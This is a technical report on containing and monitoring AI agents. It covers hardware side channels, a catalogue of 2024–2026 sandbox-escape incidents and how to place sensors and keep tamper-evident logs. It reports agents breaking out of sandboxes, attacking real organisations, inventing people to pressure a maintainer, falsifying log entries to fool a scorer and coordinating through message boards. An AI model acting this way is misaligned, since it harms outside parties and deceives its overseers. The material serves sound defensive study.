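| Channel | Bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 terabyte of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
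| Orange Book, acceptable in most settings | 1 | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 250,000 years |
| Orange Book, "high" | 100 | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| Two VMs on Amazon's cloud | 360,000 | Less than a thousandth of a second | 257 days |
| Desktop processor in the laboratory | 10 million | Less than a thousandth of a second | 9 days |

The last two rows assume that sender and receiver cooperate and keep going without interruption.

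### When the processor guesses wrong

Some hardware leaks, called transient-execution flaws, are more serious because the attacker can get data without a cooperating program to send it. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work has already changed the caches. Attackers can use those changes to work out data they had no permission to read.

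The first two, Meltdown and Spectre, became public in January 2018. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. Spectre manipulated the guesses the processor makes while running other software, so that the software exposed its own data. *EVAX* (2026) describes both as breaking memory isolation, and notes that Spectre still works on processors that stop user programs from reaching kernel memory as Meltdown does. Later in 2018, Foreshadow extracted keys from SGX, an Intel feature meant to protect a program's memory even from the operating system. *Leaking Queries On Secure Stream Processing Systems* (2025) cites Foreshadow alongside three later attacks on SGX, two of which disturbed the processor's voltage.

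A container, a hypervisor and a verified kernel can all enforce their rules correctly while the processor leaks the data those rules protect.

In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich used a Spectre flaw to read QEMU's memory from inside a VM. Their attack, VMScape, read 32 bytes per second and obtained a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes, according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*. At that speed a 256-bit key takes one second to copy, so the attack presumably spent most of the time finding it. Even a hypervisor that holds no secrets may become a confused deputy, letting a program in the guest attack the guest's kernel, according to Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE*. The fix clears the processor's stored predictions before QEMU resumes, and Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports a typical overhead of about 1%.

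New flaws of this kind appeared throughout the summer of 2026. In August two researchers at MIT showed that clearing the predictions leaves a gap, sometimes only two instructions long, before the processor uses them. On an AMD computer running a current version of Linux, they read about 5 bytes of protected memory per second. They copied the file that holds the scrambled form of the administrator's password in half their attempts, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. AMD released a patch. Blocking interruptions during the gap would probably slow computers too much. Another proposed fix looks workable on AMD processors but might make the attack more reliable on Intel processors.

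VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) reported in September that an attack on modern Intel processors had read Linux kernel memory at 8 bytes per second despite all enabled protections, and had obtained the scrambled administrator password. The attack exploited the compiler that the kernel uses for small filter programs, including the system-call filters that restrict containers. Linux developers have since changed how the kernel reuses memory for these programs.

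Confidential computing, which Airlock uses on Arm processors to protect passwords from the host, has had similar leaks. *SKYFALL* recovered data from protected VMs on AMD processors, although the attacker must already control privileged software.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers trying to steal their own secrets. OffSeq's *VMScape attack* reports no known criminal use of VMScape, and Intel's *TONTOU* (2026), the company's response to the MIT work, reports that Intel has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because a successful leak may leave no trace. But criminals also have easier methods, and hardware attacks are unreliable, as the Trail of Bits agent found.

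### Defences that give up sharing

The surest defence is to run programs that mustn't communicate on separate machines. Giving each program its own core takes less hardware, but cores on the same machine usually share a large cache and the connection to main memory. Both approaches waste capacity. The coding agents that Zheng and colleagues measured used less than 14% of a core on average, so a thousand agents with a core each would use less than 140 cores' worth of capacity. Operators use quotas so that many such programs can share the same hardware.

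Flexible quotas create a covert channel. When control groups share a core by weight, a program in a busy group can detect that the other group is idle by measuring the extra processor time it receives. A hard maximum on each group's processor time reduces this leak but doesn't remove it, because the groups still compete for the core below their limits. To hide one program's activity from another completely, the system has to reserve time for each and leave it unused when that program is idle.

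An operator can also divide a cache so that each program has its own part. This closes the channels that depend on programs competing for space in that cache, but the programs still share other hardware. For example, *Osiris* demonstrated a slower channel between two VMs on Amazon's cloud through the processor's random-number generator.

Coarser clocks make small delays harder to measure. Cloudflare Workers, which runs thousands of customers' programs inside a single process, relied heavily on this defence. Its clock stopped while a program was calculating, and a monitor moved suspicious programs into their own processes. Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* that this was insufficient, because a program with a network connection can get the time from elsewhere. Working with Cloudflare on its live service, they leaked a login token from their own test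 program at up to 12 bits per second. The previous attack leaked 2 bits per minute, so the time needed to leak a 256-bit key fell from over two hours to 21 seconds. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness, and added hardware-backed isolation between customers.

### Time protection on seL4

Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems protect time as they already protect memory, and built a version of seL4 that does so. Each group of programs gets its own part of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel. When a core switches between groups, the kernel clears the small caches and the stored predictions. Clearing takes longer if the last program left more behind, and that delay could reveal information, so the kernel always waits until the longest possible clearing time has passed. It also gives each group its own interrupts and accesses any remaining shared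 data in a fixed way.

In one test, two programs with separate parts of the cache could still communicate at 395 bits per second through the kernel they shared. Giving each program its own kernel cut the leak from 0.79 bits per signal to 0.0006. Ge and colleagues call a leak this small closed or negligible, but at the same signal rate it would still carry about 0.3 bits per second, in theory enough to send a 256-bit key in 14 minutes. A larger leak remained in one of the Intel processor's caches, probably because the kernel can't fully control how the processor fetches data in advance.

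The protection slowed programs fairly little. Most test programs on the Intel machine slowed by less than 2% when each had half the cache. The largest slowdown with full protection and a hostile neighbour was 5.5%, and one program on an Arm processor ran faster because the neighbour could no longer push its data out of the cache. But these programs were always busy, so the figures don't include the time an agent would waste while it waited for its model.

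Ge and colleagues' design also leaves out signals sent through the connection to main memory, which they thought current hardware probably couldn't block. To stop a program from leaking data deliberately, the system must run only one group at a time across all the cores. The researchers didn't require this of public clouds, whose business depends on sharing processors. In clouds, they aimed to stop only side channels, reasoning that VMs with outside connections can communicate anyway.

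Proving that time protection works requires a processor whose behaviour is known. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof is possible if the hardware meets a contract specifying which of its parts can affect timing and how the kernel can reset them. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) described time protection in a form that connects to seL4's existing proofs about information flow. It also reported that hardware of the time still lacked mechanisms needed to close the timing channels completely.

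### Small secrets and cooperating insiders

A covert channel adds little for an agent with an internet connection, because the agent can send data over that instead. The channel matters when an operator runs a sealed-off agent that handles secrets on the same hardware as an agent with outside access. If the two cooperate, the sealed agent can pass a key to the other without generating network traffic, so a cap on its outbound data would not stop the transfer. Agents that the operator wants to keep from coordinating could also communicate through shared hardware, as agents have done elsewhere through improvised message boards. Separate machines are worth their cost in these cases.

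Hardware leaks are much less useful for taking over a host, since reading memory doesn't by itself let an attacker change it, but they can help. The MIT researchers also found the kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomises to make software attacks harder, in all ten attempts, at about nine minutes each. A scrambled administrator password is useful too if the attacker can guess the original. *EVAX* notes that Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips, does let a program alter data. In the Trail of Bits test, though, every successful escape came from software flaws.

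An operator who can't afford separate machines can keep long-lived secrets off the machines that agents share, and frequently replace the secrets that remain there. If a 256-bit key changes every minute, a channel of 1 bit per second reveals at most 60 bits of it before it expires. Replacing keys would not help against the channel between Amazon's VMs, which at 360 kilobits per second could leak the whole key in under a millisecond. Limits on running time are also weak against fast channels. In one hour, a channel of 1 bit per second could leak 14 keys, and one of 360 kilobits per second could leak about five million.

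## Documented agent incidents: which boundary failed

In the main agent incidents of 2024 to 2026, some agents exploited a flaw in the software that enforced a boundary, and others misused a service they had permission to use. In several cases, a restriction that the operator believed was in force was missing. Each failure needs a different repair: fixing the flaw, narrowing the permission or checking the settings. No hardware leak was reported in any of these incidents.

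| Date and agent | Intended boundary | What failed | Consequence | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, OpenAI's o1 | A container with no control over other containers | Setting left open: the agent could command the service that manages containers | It obtained a test answer without solving the task | None published |
| From January 2026, four Claude models in outside evaluations | No internet access | Setting left open: the machines were online | Claude broke into real organisations' systems | No internet by default, with a check before each evaluation |
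| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | A sandbox with restricted outside access | Boundary broken, on instruction | It reached the internet and published details of its escape | More safeguards in later versions |
| Reported May 2026, Claude Cowork | A VM with a list of approved destinations | Permitted service misused, on an attacker's instructions | Claude uploaded a user's files to the attacker's account | The proxy rejects any credential except the session's own |
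| 8–13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents | Containers inside VMs, with no direct internet access | Boundaries broken: the container and a shared package service | Agents took over parts of Hugging Face | MicroVMs, two network layers, no package service |
| 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents | A container on an internal server | Boundary broken: the server's kernel | Agents gained root access to the server and moved into connected systems | OpenAI reinstalled the compromised servers |
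| 25–28 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 at AISI | A VM with open internet access | Permitted access misused | Agents targeted real people and software projects | Testers must justify internet access |
| 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model | A restricted training environment | Setting left open: a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups | It reached a public chatbot | A pause in training, then offline environments |
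| Reported October 2026, Claude in evaluations and internal use | Limits on web tools, and other sites' own restrictions | Permitted tools misused | Minimal, according to Anthropic | No live internet access in internal evaluations |

### Two early cases

In 2024 OpenAI tested o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on a set of hacking exercises. According to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, the target of one exercise had failed to start, so o1 couldn't solve it as intended. While looking for the cause, o1 found that the service that manages containers would accept its commands, and it used that service to get the answer. OpenAI regarded this as fairly ordinary troubleshooting, but also noted that the model, faced with an impossible goal, had gained access to more of the system and used it in an unexpected way. A 2026 incident also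 involved an impossible task and an unguarded service, and its results were much worse.

Futurism reports that a simulated user had told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape, so the incident is much better evidence of the model's ability to escape than of its inclination to. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* quotes Anthropic's system card, which describes a "moderately sophisticated" exploit that reached systems the model was not supposed to access. The researcher in charge learned of the escape from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of the escape on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic saw this behaviour in an early version with fewer safeguards.

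### A connection that nobody meant to leave open

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Claude did not reach the internet in every run reviewed, so this rate isn't the chance that an agent with an open connection will attack somebody.

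All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden text. The company Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but continued. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security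 company, and Claude used that company's credentials to enter more of its systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In all of these attacks, Claude relied on weak passwords and other well-known openings, and it found no complex flaws. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

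In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on Claude's own statements. It had rerun the Mythos 5 attack from various points with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.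 Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

### A connection that AISI allowed

The agents in the AISI incident had access to the open internet by design, so no restriction was missing. AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models, each inside a VM. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) were affected.

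In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it admits that in several cases an alert person, rather than a technical barrier, narrowly prevented it.

The VMs worked, and no agent tried to break out of one or attack AISI's own systems. But the VMs were there to protect AISI, and the people at risk were outside it, where agents could reach them through network access that AISI had chosen to leave open. One agent also left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Stronger isolation between the VMs would not have prevented this, because the contact happened on a third-party website.

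AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its hacking tests. It is also checking that its tasks can be solved as intended, because a faulty prompt had led agents in some runs to conclude that the only solution was outside the permitted scope.

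Less serious cases of the same kind came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting at data that its owner had put behind a fee or an access token. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. An operator who gives an agent a web tool is relying partly on restrictions that other people have set on their sites, and the agent may try to get around those too.

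### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face involved both broken boundaries and a misused service. OpenAI ran its agents' code in containers inside VMs and blocked direct internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use its internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package service from JFrog, and gave many of them the same login. That copy could reach the internet.

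The first failure, in May 2026, did not require a flaw in the service. Agents found that their login let them store notes there for other agents to read, and this became the first message board. Later that month some agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and in late June others gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July. It stopped giving the shared login to new runs, blocked the parts known to be vulnerable and restricted the requests that agents could make, but it kept the connection that made flaws in the service dangerous. It restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and within a day agents were using a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet.

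On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox and gained root access to the VM around it. A second agent did the same that night and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls, which did not depend on the VM, blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package service, a confused deputy that used its own network access on the agent's behalf.

Other agents had already reached the internet through the package service on 8 July, before either VM takeover, so a stronger sandbox around each agent probably would not have prevented the attack. The outbound controls worked on the path they covered, but the package service gave agents another path to the internet.

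Over the next few days, agents used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public, along with flaws in the company's systems, to run code on 41 of its production machines. They gained root access to at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. The container they used at Modal ran a customer's application that required no login. Modal confirmed that its own isolation held, and the agents did not get from that container into the rest of the platform.

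The package service was also a way into other sandboxes. One agent replaced a trusted container image in the service's store with its own so that the machine it was supposed to attack would load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

On 19 July, agents broke out of one of the package service's containers by exploiting a recently published flaw in the host's Linux kernel. They gained root access to the host and could then move through connected systems. In a separate run that day, the agents that had regained administrator access to the package service also took control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. These agents could change the network boundary as well as get past it, and they created new entry points from the public internet that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems. iximiuz Labs' blog post *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*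 concludes that "containers don't contain" because of kernel vulnerabilities. That conclusion fits containers on a host that is missing a public fix, but it is too sweeping for containers on a host with a patched kernel.

### How often agents leave when nobody tells them to

These incidents reveal little about how common such behaviour is, because organisations found them by searching for the worst cases. Anthropic built an evaluation called Siren to measure its frequency. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something that would help with the task outside each sandbox.

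According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* on the Chinese technology site DoNews, Anthropic's Siren honeypot system has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 weakened sandboxes, including Docker containers, gVisor containers and VMs. The bait may be a file, a password or a simulated internet service. Tasks may sound urgent or ask the agent to search for something, but they never instruct or permit it to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first, so an agent that escapes can't affect anything real. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

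Anthropic's Siren test distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from "misaligned use", which means using what is there without a reasonable claim to permission. The newest models, the Claude 5.5 family and Mythos 5.2, reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, considers these numbers more reassuring than they first appear. That is true for misuse, but they are less reassuring about containment, because the newest models still crossed the boundary or tried to in at least a fifth of scenarios. If the boundary protects a secret, crossing it may do all the harm, even if the agent never uses what it finds.

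Anthropic is not sure why the newer models do better. Its researchers think that training on examples of respecting limits may have helped.

The models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt described it, stated its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Anthropic also tested a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic reviewer that checks commands before they run. With the instructions, tool and reviewer combined, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

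OpenAI found an even larger effect after the Hugging Face attack. In preliminary experiments with the ExploitGym tasks, its models' tendency to compromise systems outside the exercise could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI replaced its sparse research set-up with the instructions and harness from its products. Because OpenAI changed both at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

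The wording of instructions also seems to matter. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt falsely said that there was no internet access, which gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as simulated. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the machine is misconfigured.

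### Why these rates don't describe a determined agent

An instruction changes what an agent tries to do, not what it is able to do. Let *a* be the chance that an agent tries to leave a sandbox and *f* the chance that it succeeds if it tries:

chance of escape = *a* × *f*

Instructions and training lower *a*, the share of runs in which an agent tries to leave the sandbox, while patches and better isolation lower *f*, the share of attempts that succeed. For example, instructions might reduce *a* from 25% to 1%. A determined agent always tries, so its *a* is 100% regardless of the prompt. The table compares a weak sandbox, where 90% of attempts succeed, with a repaired one, where 1% do.

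| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with instructions | Determined agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sandbox | 22.5% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Repaired sandbox | 0.25% | 0.01% | 1% |

In this example, instructions protect the weak sandbox well against an ordinary agent but do nothing against a determined one, whereas repairing the sandbox helps against both.

AISI's benchmark is good evidence that *f* is high for a weak sandbox, because advanced models reliably escaped common misconfigurations in it. An agent can become determined without having a hostile goal of its own. A user can tell it to escape, as in the Mythos Preview test, or an attacker can hide the order in a file. Training can also encourage probing. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had probed its surroundings more and more often during part of its training, because probing sometimes earned a reward.

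The rates depend heavily on the task, even for agents that nobody has told to leave the sandbox. Siren tests agents on routine work. In September, Anthropic tested its models on a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. These rates are roughly three times and more than twice, respectively, the models' rates of misaligned use in Siren. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but the gap suggests that a low rate on routine tasks is a poor guide to the rate on a hard or impossible one. Anthropic warns that Siren's figures are not the probabilities of real escapes, and that its measures are no substitute for configuring and patching the sandbox. Models that recognise a test may also behave better in it than elsewhere.

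Instructions are worth including because they take almost no effort to add and make attempts to escape rarer. But over many runs, some agents will still try, and the boundary has to stop them.

### What OpenAI rebuilt

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI put all its research containers into microVMs and at first denied them any outbound connection. It blocked their access to the package service and then removed the service from that environment.

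The permanent design requires risky code to run in a VM-based sandbox with two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one across the whole cluster. An agent that takes over its VM, as two did on 9 July, should still face a barrier it doesn't control. OpenAI also added controls to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network boundary or opening new routes out. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can reach, so that agents can't use them to bypass the isolation.

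High-risk workloads may still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. This is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves another shared service between the agents and the internet. In May, agents used OpenAI's earlier page-caching service to get online, where they found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's own site. The new restrictions are tighter, but whether they are tight enough depends partly on whether agents can make the service do things it wasn't designed to do.

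After the first redesign failed to prevent the September escape, OpenAI went further in October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an "offline world" for training and evaluation, then had its strongest models attack it. In this test, the agents found ways to escape hardened VMs, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. The result suggests that moving agents from containers to VMs is not enough to contain them.

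### What Anthropic rebuilt, and how it contains its products

Anthropic admitted in August that its evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its teams had tightened the isolation of many internal systems. But by its own account, this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those that other companies ran.

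It now asks outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run hacking tests in a hardened sandbox that connects only to the model. Evaluators should keep access keys outside the sandbox, verify the configuration before every evaluation, and confirm that each challenge has a solution. They should also let the model under test look for weaknesses first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic now runs its own riskiest hacking tests under stronger isolation. Both companies have moved most of the way towards Alderson's rule of testing hacking ability only on computers with no internet connection, though Anthropic still allows exceptions.

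Its products need more access than an evaluation does, and Anthropic contains each of them differently:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat service | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, deleted after each session | Nothing on the user's computer |
| Claude Code, for programmers | The user's computer, in a sandbox enforced by the operating system | Files to read, the project folder to write in, and no network unless the user allows it |
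| Claude Cowork, for office work | A VM on the user's computer | The folders the user connects and a list of approved destinations |

The differences reflect who uses each product. A programmer can usually judge whether a command is safe, so Claude Code began by asking for approval before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Because users paid less attention as they received more requests, Anthropic added the sandbox, which cut approval requests by 84% by letting Claude work freely inside it. Office workers often can't interpret a command, so Cowork has a fixed boundary that doesn't rely on their judgement.

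Outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project folder run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The trust check came too late, so Anthropic changed Claude Code to read a project's settings only after the user agrees. In Cowork, after a user's files were uploaded to an attacker's account, Anthropic added a proxy inside the VM that accepts only the credential issued for that session. Claude can still reach the approved destination, but no longer with somebody else's key.

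Anthropic has also moved some software out of the VM for convenience. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the VM, so users couldn't use it at all if the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness out and kept only the agent's code inside, which it says reduced security only slightly. It also moved out the small programs that connect Claude to local databases and other tools, because they often didn't work in the VM. The VM no longer limits what these programs can do, and Anthropic treats them as software that the user has chosen to install.

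### Is misconfiguration part of the boundary?

Anthropic's July report distinguished its incidents from OpenAI's because OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Claude had gone through an open path. *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026), a trade publication's article on the news, put both companies' incidents in one category of failure. The distinction matters for judging isolation technology, because an incident involving an open path provides no evidence of how well a closed one would have held.

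Some security engineers would put OpenAI's case in the same class. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it "a major security operational failure". The agents were isolated from one another except for a shared component with network access. Horatau describes this as bad design rather than clever hacking. Web browser designers, by comparison, plan on the assumption that an attacker will eventually take over part of the sandbox.

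In six of the nine cases in the first table, agents did not have to break their own sandbox. AISI's VMs and Modal's containers held, though AISI's agents never attacked the VMs. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used several misconfigurations, but it found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox software to reach outside resources.

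Misconfiguration explains a containment failure but does not excuse it, though people sometimes offer it as a defence. For an agent looking for a way out, a wrong setting is the easiest flaw to exploit. Anderson's reference monitor has to check every attempt at access, and a machine with a forgotten internet connection fails that requirement as completely as one with a faulty kernel. A package service that can reach the internet on an agent's behalf belongs to the trusted computing base, whether or not anyone has listed it there. Even the seL4 proofs assume that the configuration matches the intended policy.

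Misconfigurations are also hard to avoid at the scale AI companies work. If each environment has a 99.9% chance of being configured correctly, and errors are independent, an operator with 1,000 environments has a 63% chance of at least one error. For years such an error might have done no harm, because the programs inside didn't search for it. OpenAI now expects agents to find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment, so it tests its settings continually.

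A missing restriction is much easier to detect than an unknown kernel flaw. A short program can try to connect to the internet from inside every sandbox and block the agent from starting if the connection succeeds. That check would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. It would not have caught the flaws in OpenAI's package service, because a simple attempt to connect would have correctly failed there. As operators remove the easy ways out, agents that still try to leave will have to attack the isolation software itself, and OpenAI found in its own tests in October that some agents could escape from hardened VMs.

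## What monitoring a contained agent needs

If agents can escape even hardened VMs, an operator has to notice an attempt and stop it before it does much harm. This requires sensors the agent can't switch off, records it can't secretly rewrite, and someone with the authority to act on an alarm. OpenAI had some of these safeguards in the summer of 2026. It received several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not stop the agents in time.

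### Where to put the sensors

A sensor inside the agent's VM has the best view, because it can record every command and file by name. It is also the easiest to attack, since an agent with root privileges may be able to stop it or make it report false information. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Garfinkel and Rosenblum compared this position with the alternatives and proposed monitoring from the hypervisor instead.

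| Position of the sensor | What it can see | If the agent takes over the guest's kernel | If the sensor crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program in the guest | Commands, files and processes | The agent can blind it or falsify its reports | The agent carries on unobserved |
| The guest's kernel | The same, plus system calls | The agent can blind it or falsify its reports | The guest may crash, or carry on unobserved |
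| The network | Only traffic in and out | It keeps working | Traffic usually continues unobserved, because other machines share the connection |
| The hypervisor | The guest's memory, processor state and devices | It keeps working, but the agent may mislead it | The hypervisor can pause the VM until the sensor restarts |

A hypervisor can read only raw memory and processor settings, not files or processes. To list the running programs, the monitor must reconstruct the list from the guest kernel's records, which requires information about how the kernel arranges them in memory. An agent that controls the kernel can change those records, so the reconstructed list may be wrong. Garfinkel and Rosenblum point out that simpler checks, such as searching memory for known malicious code, still work in that case. The hypervisor can also still restrict the guest's devices.

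Monitoring from the hypervisor adds some risk, because the monitor has to read data that the agent may have written to attack it, and any code added to the hypervisor may contain a flaw that lets the agent out. Hypervisor monitoring also conflicts with confidential computing, which stops the host from reading a VM's memory. Airlock avoids that conflict by recording files and connections in a second VM, but it does not record what happens inside the first.

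With containers, an operator can put sensors in the host's kernel, outside the container, but an agent that exploits a kernel flaw can still reach them. OpenAI's agents took over a host this way on 19 July. OpenAI says that just over an hour earlier, agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud service for managing passwords and keys, including the credentials of OpenAI's monitoring sensors. The company does not report that the agents used those credentials. Still, a monitoring system's credentials shouldn't be stored where the monitored agents could reach them, and the sensors should send their records to another machine as they make them.

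### Records that reveal tampering

Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, or roughly 7%. These entries showed a different command from the one that had run. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The agents falsified entries to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

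OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. If both accounts are right, the company had at least two records of the same actions, and only one was reliable. Agents could also edit some logs inside their containers, but these were copies, so the edits did not alter the main record.

One safeguard is an append-only log, like the remote ledger that Airlock uses. To make tampering evident, the logging software can also link the entries with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes:

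fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

If someone alters entry 50, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate those fingerprints, so the software also signs the entries with a secret key stored elsewhere. A witness on another machine can also keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. Then even an attacker who steals the signing key can't change old entries without creating a mismatch with the witness's copy.

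*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that runs each agent in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The agent can reach the outside only through a few channels that the host controls. A signing program outside the VM must approve each action and record its decision before the host starts a command in the VM, opens a connection or changes the user's files. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, which anyone with the exported files can check offline.

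Tracekit Box stops work when it can't keep proper records. If the signer stops responding, the host refuses all further commands and connections. If the system can't save an important record, such as the use of a password, it stops the VM and notes the loss. The one exception, made to save space, is that when an agent makes more than 20 forbidden connection attempts a second, the system only counts the extra ones.

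The main gaps in the records are what programs do inside the VM when nothing crosses its boundary, and whether data sent to an approved destination was harmless. In all of Ghosh's tests, the signer also ran under the same user account as the host software. The agent could not reach the signing key from its VM, but an agent that escaped and took over that account could have signed false entries. A witness would catch changes to old entries, but not new entries that were false.

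An operator needs a second record from a sensor outside the agent's reach, because a hash chain or signed log preserves false entries along with true ones. Neither would have corrected the false entries in OpenAI's transcripts, which were wrong when the system first wrote them. Wijk and colleagues made a check of this kind by taking 100 messages from the agents' board and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. They had to estimate when each action took place, because the transcripts gave times only for the start and end of a run.

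### What to watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | Example from the OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Resource use | Unexpected work, or a shared service under strain | The package service failed on 4 July |
| Privilege changes | An agent gaining root or creating an administrator account | Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| Identity and control-plane calls | An agent using credentials to change machines, permissions or networks | Unusual calls of this kind set off the alert of 19 July |
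| Outbound traffic, including blocked attempts | An agent looking for a way out | Network controls blocked an agent's connection on 9 July |
| Decoy credentials | An agent trying passwords it has found | None reported, but OpenAI is now adding decoys |
| Activity across runs | Agents working together | About 1,200 agents used one message board |

The control plane is the set of services that create machines, assign permissions and change network routes. Ordinary coding work seldom needs it, so an agent's call to it is worth investigating even if the call fails. A decoy credential is a fake password or key that no legitimate program has reason to use, so nearly every alarm it triggers is real. However, it detects only agents that try to use it.

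Monitors that examine each run separately can miss cooperation between agents. If one agent leaves an odd file on a package server, it may look like a minor fault. If hundreds of agents read that file and leave others, they are probably communicating. To detect this, the operator has to combine records from every run with those of the services the runs share.

The kernel already keeps the counters used to enforce quotas, so a monitor can use them as an additional source of data with little extra overhead. They show sustained work clearly. Coding agents normally use little processor time, so one that keeps a core fully busy for hours is worth checking. Memory use is a noisier signal because legitimate test runs also cause large spikes.

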